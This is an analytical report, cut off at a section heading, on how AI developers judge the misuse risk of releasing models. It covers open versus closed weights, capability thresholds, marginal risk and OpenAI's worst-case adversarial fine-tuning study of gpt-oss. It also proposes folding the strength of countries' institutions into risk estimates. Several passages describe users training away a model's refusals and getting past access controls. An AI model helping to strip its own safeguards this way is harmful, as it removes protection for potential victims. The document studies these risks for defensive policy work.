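# Judging the misuse risk of released AI models by the strength of the institutions that must contain it

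## How the release of an AI model is judged today

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the company that trained it use it. Before a release, the large developers review what harm could follow, mostly under their own written policies. These reviews cover several dangers, including misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computers, defrauding people or working on a biological weapon.

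Published reviews of AI models contain a great deal about the model and comparable models, but little about the people and institutions that would have to defend against its misuse. The same model can do different amounts of harm in different countries. Suppose a developer releases a capable model in every country on the same day. In one country, hospitals patch their servers within days, an agency inspects the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and a police unit can trace online fraud. Another country has none of this. To predict the harm, a reviewer would need to know what the model can do, what people could already do without it, who has a motive to misuse it, which targets they could reach, how well those targets are defended, and how fast anyone could repair the damage.

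### Closed models, open weights and the options between them

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model the weights stay with the developer, who offers the model as a service and can monitor its use, limit it or end it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts guided, list seven degrees of access:

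- fully closed, where nobody outside can interact with the model
- hosted access through one application, such as a chatbot
- access through a programming interface, so that customers can send requests from their own software
- access to fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further for their own needs
- weights available for download
- weights, training data and code available for download, under a licence that restricts their use
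- weights, data and code available for download without restrictions

The models in the first four entries usually count as closed. Journalists and companies often call the others "open source", although most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private. A developer can also release a model in stages, to progressively larger groups.

Open weights have benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities and small firms can only study or adapt a model that someone else has paid to train. With open weights, they can tune it for a minority language or for medical notes, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

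A weight release is permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private drives and other people can upload them again. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, so it cannot notice a pattern of abuse and block the account behind it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train those refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

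A review before a weight release is the developer's last point of control, whereas the developer of a closed model can still correct a mistake after release. However, users do find ways around the safeguards of closed models, and thieves could steal the weights, in which case the most capable models would circulate without any safeguards. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

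### Capability thresholds

Developers rely on two tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. One is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires more safeguards or forbids release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The framework concerns severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

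Each area has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is in development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use.

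OpenAI first runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask outside experts for deeper studies, and recommends a decision to the company's leadership, which has the final say. Publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new review, because the tests have to approximate what an adversary could get the model to do, and an adversary who has the weights can get it to do more.

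The wording has been stable so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts cyber and weapons risks into three tiers. Its middle tiers keep the 2021 baseline and the phrase about reasonably hardened targets. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But on 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model had neared the Critical level in cybersecurity.

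These thresholds describe abilities, but the cyber threshold also depends on an assumption about defenders. A target is "reasonably hardened" only relative to a normal standard of defence, and the policies do not tie that standard to any country. The lowest cyber tier in the newer framework includes models that give material technical assistance to attackers who use known methods. These methods work best against systems with known vulnerabilities that have not been patched. A model could therefore be in the lowest tier, with the lightest consequences for its release, and still help considerably in an attack on a health ministry that runs ten-year-old software. The weapons thresholds have a similar gap. OpenAI's description of the Critical level in biology mentions that few societal safeguards would be available against a novel agent, but it does not distinguish between countries.

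### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss study

The other test is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and information already make possible. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a search engine or a model already on the internet, withholding a new model deprives people of its benefits without protecting anyone. The result depends on the baseline. A reviewer can compare the new model with a world without advanced AI, with the best open-weight models, or with the best closed models, whose developers can still block abusers. The same model may appear to add a lot of risk compared with the first baseline and none compared with the last.

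In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how a team at the company judged the danger beforehand. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the published model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could make of it. The team therefore tested a version of the larger gpt-oss model that it had adapted for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. In both fields it compared this version with OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. In biology it also compared it with three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). Because nobody can intervene after the weights are released, the team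 relied more on the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

In biology, the adapted model scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it was a single point ahead. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, and its lead was statistically significant on a new test that asked for the cause of failed laboratory experiments. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, collaborated on a further set of tests, and the results were less reassuring. On average, the adapted model was level with o3 and scored some three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

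The cyber results were weaker. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any test. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed the attack without hints from the testers. The adaptation barely helped, and most failures came from general mistakes, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a program would take to run. The team concluded that every model it tested was meaningfully below High in cyber ability. Overall, it found that the adapted model stayed below o3 on average, and that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

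The team did not adapt the rival models in the same way as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what those models could do in the worst case and probably made gpt-oss look more novel than it was. It also worked with fairly small sets of training material and simple software tools, so a better equipped adversary might get more out of gpt-oss than the team did. Some of the scores have margins of error several points wide. OpenAI was also judging its own product, with SecureBio as a partial outside check. The study is still a careful comparison of models, and it is more informative than a count of refusals.

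But the evaluation compares the new model only with other models and, on some of the biology tests, with human experts. It doesn't measure anyone's defences, so every score would have been the same whether all the world's hospitals had patched their systems that summer or none had. The fact that o3 can do about as much shows that the added risk is small only if attackers can already get roughly as much help from existing models as they would from the new one. o3 was a closed model whose developer could watch its users and cut them off, so the comparison with the open-weight rivals is better evidence of the effect of publishing the weights. The paper ends with a call for broader investment in technologies that make society more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

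### Small increments over many releases

A test of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, can approve every release in a series even as the total risk grows. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial one, even if each looks acceptable at the time. Wallace and colleagues share this concern and advise developers of open-weight models to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

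A rule that limits only how much each model adds to the existing risk puts no limit on the total increase over many releases. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers accept any model that adds no more than 5 per cent to the risk existing at the time. If R is the risk before the first release and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is R × 1.05ⁿ. That is 63 per cent above R after ten releases and 165 per cent above it after twenty, though every release complied with the rule. If the reviewers had instead limited the total risk to 25 per cent above R, they would have rejected the fifth model. Real risks do not compound this regularly, because models that offer the same help overlap and defences may improve between releases.

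The 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold works against this drift. A model that gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 counts as High, however many similar models are already in circulation. Competitors' releases come back in at the next stage, though, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things it considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have deployed. The framework also has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

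- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

A sensible argument for such a clause is that once a dangerous ability is freely available, strict controls on a second model with the same ability inconvenience honest users and barely slow an attacker, who will use the first model. The argument against it is that each company can cite another as its justification. The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does rule out matching the least careful developer. But a company could still be only slightly more careful than that developer, and a third company could settle between the two. The first condition is itself a marginal test, so a series of small adjustments could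 satisfy it.

OpenAI is not the only developer that measures risk relative to its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that several of the companies did this, which the reviewers thought could let standards weaken collectively over time. Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This matters particularly for accumulated risk, because a company that has never stated a tolerable total has no figure at which to stop a series of small increases. The review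 graded written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice than its document suggests.

### Institutional capacity, resilience and adaptation

Thresholds and marginal risk both focus on the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places the model at the start of a longer chain: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Decisions about what to train and who gets access affect the first two steps, while the later steps depend on the society into which the model is released.

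They call work on the later links "adaptation", meaning changes in society that reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They distinguish three kinds of intervention and illustrate them with a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing messages (deceptive emails tailored to particular employees) to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer.

- *Avoid.* Society makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. The company could make it more difficult for outsiders to find the names and contact details of its staff.
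- *Defend.* The criminal sends the messages anyway, and society reduces the chance that they succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such messages.
- *Remedy.* The criminal gets in, and society limits what follows. The company could have planted false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files cannot rely on them.

A large part of the case for adaptation is that these measures leave the model unchanged and each would work against several models at once, including those from developers with no safety policy. Bernardi and colleagues argue that control at the source will become less feasible as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions on a model also affect legitimate users,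 since removing knowledge of viruses may hinder a terrorist but also hinders medical students.

Adaptation, however, depends on someone being able to do the work. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt effectively, meaning that it can keep this cycle going. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The broader sense is more useful for judging a release, because a country's ability to withstand an attack next month depends on the defences it already has as well as on its ability to build new ones. Societal resilience in this sense includes such things as spare power supplies and a public that is hard to fool.

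Institutional capacity is what a society's public bodies and critical organisations can actually do to prevent, detect, stop and repair harm. A country can have a cybersecurity law and an agency to enforce it, yet lack this capacity because nobody is on duty when an attack comes. Bernardi and colleagues list institutional capacity among the conditions for putting any adaptation into practice. They mean that suitable institutions exist for solving collective action problems, and that organisations have the technical, financial and institutional means to monitor AI risks and respond to them.

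Their paper offers a conceptual framework without measurements, and they expressly make no claim about how likely their example threats are or how well the suggested responses would work. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of most resilience measures against AI risks, and noted that the right measures differ with geography, language and economic conditions. Institutions may also adapt too slowly, since countries took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood, and a new model can be on computers everywhere within a day. Institutions plausibly make a large difference to the harm a model does, but it is much less clear how large the difference is for a given model in a given country.

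Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of AI as given and ask how society should adjust to it. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model must instead take society's institutions as given, at least for the time being. If the strength of those institutions should affect the decision, the developer might have reason to hold back a model that adds little to what competitors offer, because the hospitals and police forces that would have to deal with its misuse cannot cope with even that small addition. The developer might also have reason to release a stronger model later, once those institutions can cope with it.

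## Adding the strength of institutions to a risk estimate

Some methods for assessing the misuse risk of AI models already include the strength of institutions, so a reviewer can take it into account in a release decision. They are much less specific about whose institutions the reviewer should examine and how strong those institutions have to be.

### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Researchers who study the dangers of open weights have often disagreed because they were examining different parts of the same problem. One group could show that a language model gives accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, another that the same information is on the public internet, and both could be right. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed a common procedure for judging marginal risk. They adapted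 it from threat modelling, a practice in computer security in which analysts work out who might attack a system, by what means and against which defences. For each kind of misuse, the analyst takes six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who that might be and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
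4. Set out the evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps on existing defences and ease of defence partly concern institutions. Under existing defences, the analyst should explain how "society (or specific entities or jurisdictions)" deals with the threat. Kapoor and colleagues give spam filters and laws against distributing child sexual abuse material as examples. Such a law protects people only where police investigate and courts convict, so a full answer would differ between countries. The bracketed words allow an analyst to answer for one jurisdiction but do not require it. An analyst who writes that email providers filter out phishing messages has completed the step without saying whether a victim in Lagos or Lyon could get help when a message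 gets past the filter.

The strength of institutions affects the estimate of a model's marginal risk. A filter that catches phishing messages may work equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, in which case a new model adds little risk. In other cases the defences fail. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated abuse images, which may overwhelm law enforcement. Whether they do depends on the number of cases and investigators, which both vary between police forces.

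Their worked example on cybersecurity concerns software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low at the time because attackers had long had such tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems and can run the tools first and patch what they find. But they note that using these tools depends on a defender's resources. They also state that their conclusion assumes defenders will keep their lead in access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve. These assumptions are reasonable for a large software company but doubtful for a town's water utility with no security staff. An analyst who took the same six steps for that utility might not judge the marginal risk to be low.

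For their other worked example, non-consensual sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. The models run on ordinary laptops and phones, and convincing defences are hard to find anywhere. Differences between countries' institutions would matter less here, because even strong institutions have few ways to prevent the harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The procedure offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so they don't present it as a complete method for deciding on releases. But it shows that an estimate of marginal risk always includes a judgement about defenders, even when the analyst doesn't state it.

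### A threshold that depends on the receiving society

The framework by Tse and colleagues makes that judgement part of the threshold itself. It is the joint work of Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. A reviewer considers four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment:* the setting in which the model runs, including the field of use, the local rules and the available oversight.
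- *Threat source:* whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. Attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools for bypassing safeguards to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.
- *Enabling capability:* what the model can do without additional safeguards. For an open-weight model this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training.
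- *Societal resilience:* a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it.

The environment, the threat source and the capability together determine how much risk a release creates. The release crosses the threshold when that risk is more than the society is resilient enough to absorb safely. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same capability can be above the threshold for one society and below it for another. They add that what matters is the society's resilience at the time of release, so a model that was too dangerous last year could become acceptable without changing.

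The principle is clear, and OpenAI's thresholds contain nothing comparable, but the framework gives reviewers little help in applying it. It lists things that contribute to resilience, such as teaching people to recognise misinformation, better cybersecurity infrastructure and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA. But it gives no indicators, units or minimum level, and it recommends judging the four dimensions together instead of testing each separately. If a country screens DNA orders carefully but has poorly protected hospitals, two reviewers could disagree about whether it is resilient, and the framework would not help them settle the matter.

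The reviewer would also need to know which society to assess. The framework refers to "the receiving society" without specifying which one, even though it notes in its discussion of the deployment environment that anyone can download an open-weight model and use it under any regulatory regime. The threshold could depend on the developer's home country, the average country or the weakest one, and these choices could lead to opposite decisions.

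The last step is to place the model in one of three zones:

- *Green:* the developer may publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards.
- *Yellow:* the risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and the hosting platforms, and the release is restricted or staged.
- *Red:* the developer suspends or postpones the release, because the model has crossed a red line for an area such as cyber attacks or biological threats.

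None of these descriptions mentions resilience, and the procedure does not require the reviewer to estimate it before choosing a zone. Resilience is at most implicit, in that a risk is acceptable only if society can bear it. The discussion of uncertainty is mainly about how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The framework also calls for developers to check periodically whether trends in capability have shifted the appropriate threshold, but it does not call for a similar check on institutions, although by its own principle a change in them would shift the threshold too.

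*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) could supply some of the missing detail. The framework is designed for use alongside tests of AI models and sorts a country's indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means of responding to a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists. If a country proved resilient to cyber attacks, a developer might give a model's offensive cyber skills lower priority there. If the country proved weak, the developer might choose different tests or make the model refuse more requests.

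Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, without calculating an overall score. They identified weak points, including supplies for health emergencies and gaps in the cyber workforce, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody had defined an adequate level. They also had trouble separating vulnerability from coping capacity, since good public services are part of coping capacity and also reduce vulnerability. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond in any meaningful way, but found this definition, though precise, too difficult to put into practice and settled for a looser one.

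### The estimate as a formula

The definition that Gandhi and colleagues rejected is still useful for working out what an estimate needs. It separates the harm that attackers would do without opposition from the part that institutions prevent or repair. For a given kind of misuse in a given country over a year, one can write:

**added harm = attempts × rise in success rate before defence × share of attacks not stopped × loss per success × share of loss not repaired**

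"Before defence" means that the attacker has produced something that would work if nobody intervened, such as functioning ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The rise in the success rate is the model's contribution, and tests of the model can provide some evidence about it if they show what attackers could already do without the model. The share of attacks not stopped and the share of loss not repaired depend on institutions.

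In this example with invented figures, criminals in each of two countries make 1,000 attempts a year. A new model raises their success rate before defence from 10 to 30 per cent, and each successful attack costs $1 million. The country with stronger institutions stops 90 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and recovers half of the remaining loss. The country with weaker institutions stops 50 per cent and recovers a tenth.

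| | Stronger country | Weaker country |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Additional attacks that would work without defence | 200 | 200 |
| Additional attacks that get through | 20 | 100 |
| Loss before repair | $20 million | $100 million |
| Added harm after repair | $10 million | $90 million |

The same model does nine times as much additional harm in the weaker country. Most of the difference comes from weaker defence, which lets through five times as many attacks. Weaker repair multiplies the harm by a further 1.8.

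Multiplying factors in this way is common in cybersecurity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Factor Analysis of Information Risk as the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk. Analysts using this method estimate how often attackers act, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. They enter a range for each factor, since nobody knows the exact values, and a computer samples from the ranges many times to produce a range for the total.

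The published work on AI misuse that most resembles the formula is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the non-profit SaferAI. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. To get the expected annual damage, each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The team first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Experts, and language models prompted to act as experts, then estimated how the factors would change with AI systems that reach given scores on two tests of hacking skill. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions,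 because the method is new and the uncertainties are large.

All four factors contributed to the increase across the nine models, but the formula above simplifies by assuming that a model only makes attempts more likely to succeed. It may also let criminals make more attempts. If the attempts in the example doubled to 2,000 while the success rate rose to 30 per cent, the number of attacks that would work without defence would grow from 100 to 600, an increase of 500 instead of 200. The added harm would be $25 million in the stronger country and $225 million in the weaker one. The ratio between them would remain nine to one as long as each country stops the same share of attacks and repairs the same share of the harm as before.

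Murray and colleagues do not include a separate factor for institutions. They treat the level of defence as a property of the type of target and take their sectors from American and British lists of critical infrastructure. Their ransomware models distinguish small companies from large ones. A small clinic in a country with an effective cyber agency therefore belongs in the same category as one in a country without such an agency. This simplification is sensible for a study of how AI changes attacks, since every additional distinction means more figures to estimate from scarce data. A reviewer who wanted to compare countries would have to estimate separately how defence affects the probability of success.

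The number of attempts is also hard to estimate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or vague. It proposes describing attackers before any tests begin, by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A reviewer could then specify, for example, that 1,000 attempts means 1,000 attempts by small criminal groups with a few weeks to spend on each. Estimates are much harder for biological weapons. There may be no attempt in most years, but a single success could be catastrophic, so the formula multiplies a very small number by a very large one and the result depends almost entirely on guesses. The formula is better suited to fraud and ransomware, where attacks are frequent enough to count.

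### Exposure can reverse the order

In the example so far, both countries face the same number of attempts. But a rich country with online banking, connected factories and digital health records offers criminals far more to attack than a country where most people pay in cash. Exposure is the number and value of the targets that a given kind of misuse could reach in a society. In the formula, it affects the number of attempts and the loss per success.

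If the stronger country in the example faces 20,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, its added harm rises from $10 million to $200 million, more than twice that of the weaker country. This happens even though it still stops 90 per cent of the attacks and recovers half of the loss. The stronger country has more added harm than the weaker one whenever it faces more than nine times as many attempts. A reviewer who treated a ranking of countries by institutional strength as a ranking by expected harm could therefore overlook the places with the largest losses.

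Attackers also choose their targets. They may favour the stronger country because it has more money, or the weaker one because fewer attacks fail and the police rarely investigate. The number of attempts therefore depends partly on defence. If the weaker country improved its defences, some criminals might move elsewhere, but the formula does not show how many.

In the study by Murray and colleagues, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI for one of the attack models. They disagreed much more about its effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, than about its effect on probabilities. Exposure affects risk through these same quantities. A tenfold uncertainty in the number of attempts would be enough to change which of the two countries in the example is worse off.

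The result also depends on the unit of harm. Suppose the weaker country has an annual output of $10 billion and the stronger one $1 trillion. A loss of $90 million is then 0.9 per cent of the weaker country's output, while $200 million is 0.02 per cent of the stronger country's. The stronger country loses more dollars, but the weaker one loses 45 times as large a share of its output. Similarly, according to the Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, most of the people whom natural disasters kill, injure or make homeless live in developing countries, while the economic costs fall mainly on industrialised ones. A reviewer who counts only dollars will tend to find the greatest harm where property is most valuable. Deaths and interrupted treatment may be a better measure of the harm from an attack that shuts down hospitals.

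### The INFORM Risk Index

That methodology belongs to an index that has combined hazards with the strength of institutions since 2014. The European Commission runs INFORM together with United Nations agencies and other humanitarian organisations, which use it to see where crises are likely to exceed a country's ability to cope. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, gives the formula as:

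**risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓**

*Hazard and exposure* covers the probability that events such as earthquakes, floods or armed conflict will physically affect people. Hazard and exposure form one dimension because a cyclone creates no risk where nobody lives. *Vulnerability* covers social and economic conditions, such as poverty and the number of people with limited access to health care. *Lack of coping capacity* covers institutions, including programmes to reduce disaster risk, and the infrastructure for emergency response and recovery. The 2024 edition of the INFORM Risk index draws on 74 indicators for 191 countries, according to *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024).

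INFORM and the harm formula both multiply their factors, so the result is zero if any factor is zero, and both count the weakness of institutions instead of their strength. Within coping capacity, INFORM also separates preparation from response and recovery, which resembles the division between stopping attacks and repairing losses.

But INFORM takes the cube root of the product, a geometric mean that gives the three dimensions equal weight and keeps the result on the same 0 to 10 scale as the scores. If one country's score for lack of coping capacity is nine times another's and the other scores are equal, its risk score is only about 2.1 times as high, whereas a ninefold difference in one factor of the harm formula makes the harm nine times as high. INFORM is meant to sort countries into classes of risk, not to predict losses in dollars, so a developer who read its scores as losses would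 greatly underestimate the differences between countries.

INFORM also measures a country's total risk, whereas a developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much risk the model would add. The index has no term for a new hazard that appears on a particular day, as a released model does. A developer could borrow the index's structure and some of its data on institutions, but would have to estimate the model's effect separately.

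The audit found that countries' scores and risk classes change little under other reasonable ways of combining the dimensions and filling gaps in the data. This supports the calculation, but Lagüera González and Smallenbroek note that a good index needs more than statistical soundness, because correlations among indicators do not necessarily reflect their real influence on risk. The harm formula has not had even this kind of test.

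INFORM gives each country one score for coping capacity, whether the hazard is a flood or an epidemic. This choice is defensible in an index for humanitarian agencies, since a working civil service and passable roads help in most emergencies, but it is harder to defend when the hazard is changing. The Joint Research Centre also publishes a version of the index for the future climate, which so far adjusts only hazard and exposure, not vulnerability or coping capacity. Yet *Impact and risk*, from the World Bank's disaster-risk facility (GFDRR), explains that climate change can intensify a hazard and weaken a society's resilience at the same time. When it does both, an estimate that updates only the hazard will be too low.

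### Defences that change with the attack

The same difficulty arises with AI, and it is the most serious objection to the two-country calculation. A country's record of stopping 90 per cent of attacks covers only the attacks that people have been able to make so far. A new model may make other attacks possible, and the country may not stop 90 per cent of those.

In the example, the stronger country faced 100 attacks a year before the release that would have worked without defence. It stopped 90 of them. The other 10 caused $1 million of damage each, and half of that was repaired, leaving an annual loss of $5 million. With the new model there are 300 such attacks a year. If the country still stops 90 per cent, its annual loss rises by $10 million to $15 million. But if the model also helps criminals get past the country's usual controls, and the country stops only 60 per cent, then 120 attacks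 get through and the loss rises by $55 million to $60 million. The weaker country's added harm would then be less than twice the stronger country's, instead of nine times, even if the weaker country still stopped half of its attacks.

A small error in estimating the share of attacks a country stops matters more when the country is well defended. Harm depends on the attacks that get through, and in such a country few do. If a reviewer believes that a country stops 90 per cent of attacks and the true figure is 85, then 50 per cent more attacks get through than the reviewer expected. If the reviewer believes 50 per cent and the true figure is 45, only 10 per cent more get through. Reviewers therefore need the most precise figures for the countries that look safest.

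An increase in the number of attacks can also overwhelm an institution, even if the attacks are no more sophisticated than before. A spam filter can check a million messages about as easily as a thousand, but investigators and incident responders have limited hours. Suppose the stronger country's defence is a team that can stop 90 attacks a year, and the weaker country's team can stop 50. With 100 attacks a year, the teams stop 90 and 50 per cent, as in the original example. With 300 attacks and the same staff, 210 get through in the stronger country and 250 in the weaker one. Both teams were already fully occupied, so all 200 additional attacks get through in each country. The added harm is $100 million in the stronger country and $180 million in the weaker one, and the difference comes entirely from repair. This is an extreme case, because most real defences combine automatic controls with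 human work, but it shows why a reviewer should ask how much spare capacity an institution has as well as what share of cases it handles now.

More capable models may also change which victims attackers can reach. Murray and colleagues use "target uplift" to describe AI helping attackers go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. They studied it by comparing pairs of otherwise similar attacks, such as ransomware against a small company and against a large one. The idea also applies to countries, and it suggests that weaker institutions may not always mean more added harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the success rate after defence in a country with very poor defences is already 80 per cent with old tools, and a new model raises it to 90. In a country with moderate defences the model raises the rate from 20 to 60 per cent, and in a very well-defended country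 from 1 to 5. Out of 1,000 attempts, the model adds 100 successes in the first country, 400 in the second and 40 in the third. The country with moderate defences has the largest increase, but the one with the poorest defences still has the highest total. A reviewer who looks only at marginal risk might conclude that a release hardly matters for the worst-defended country, because existing tools already do so much damage there.

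Capacity can also rise after a release, since defenders can use AI too. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the ability to analyse signals at machine speed would favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Zhang is more doubtful, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard them all, and because AI tools still make too many mistakes for defenders to trust them fully in critical systems. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance uncertain. How quickly each side adapts may matter as much as its ability. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That is one expert's opinion, but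 hospitals do have to keep old equipment running and cannot simply switch off a system to replace it.

Better mathematics helps only to a degree. Jackson and colleagues note that simple risk models often treat their factors as independent, and that established cybersecurity frameworks cannot represent a rapid rise in capability that changes which vulnerabilities attackers can exploit. They discuss Bayesian networks as an alternative. These diagrams of causes and effects make the probability of each event depend on the events before it. In such a network, the share of attacks a country stops could depend on the AI model's capability, the number of attacks and the staff on duty, and analysts could revise the estimate as incidents occur. However, they would have to estimate many more probabilities. Experts find it hard to give well-calibrated figures for these, and there are no incidents to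 learn from before a model is released.

For each country, a reviewer needs to estimate how capacity would change as attacks become more capable and more numerous, which a single score cannot show. Tests before release could provide part of this estimate. The developer could run the model against simulated networks, one defended like a typical hospital in a country with strong institutions and another like a hospital in a country with weak ones, and compare how often it gets through. These tests would cover technical controls but reveal little about a police force's backlog or a health ministry's ability to restore its services. For those, the reviewer would have to start from past performance and allow for the possibility that the next attacks will be harder to deal with.

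## Whose institutions count when a model reaches every country

A reviewer who includes institutional strength in a risk estimate must decide whose institutions to examine. Tse and colleagues write of a single receiving society, but most releases have many. A receiving society is any society whose people or infrastructure someone could harm with the model, even if no one there uses it. For an open-weight model, this means practically every country, since the developer cannot control where copies go.

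The developer of a hosted model can at least try to limit where it is used by refusing accounts from certain countries, checking payment details and blocking network addresses. Some users will get around these controls by buying access from a reseller or using a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Even when these controls work, they don't limit where the victims are. If a developer offers a model only in a country with excellent police and hospitals, a fraudster there can still use it against pensioners in another country. To protect people in weakly defended countries, the developer also has to monitor what its customers do.

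### Strong institutions at home, weak ones abroad

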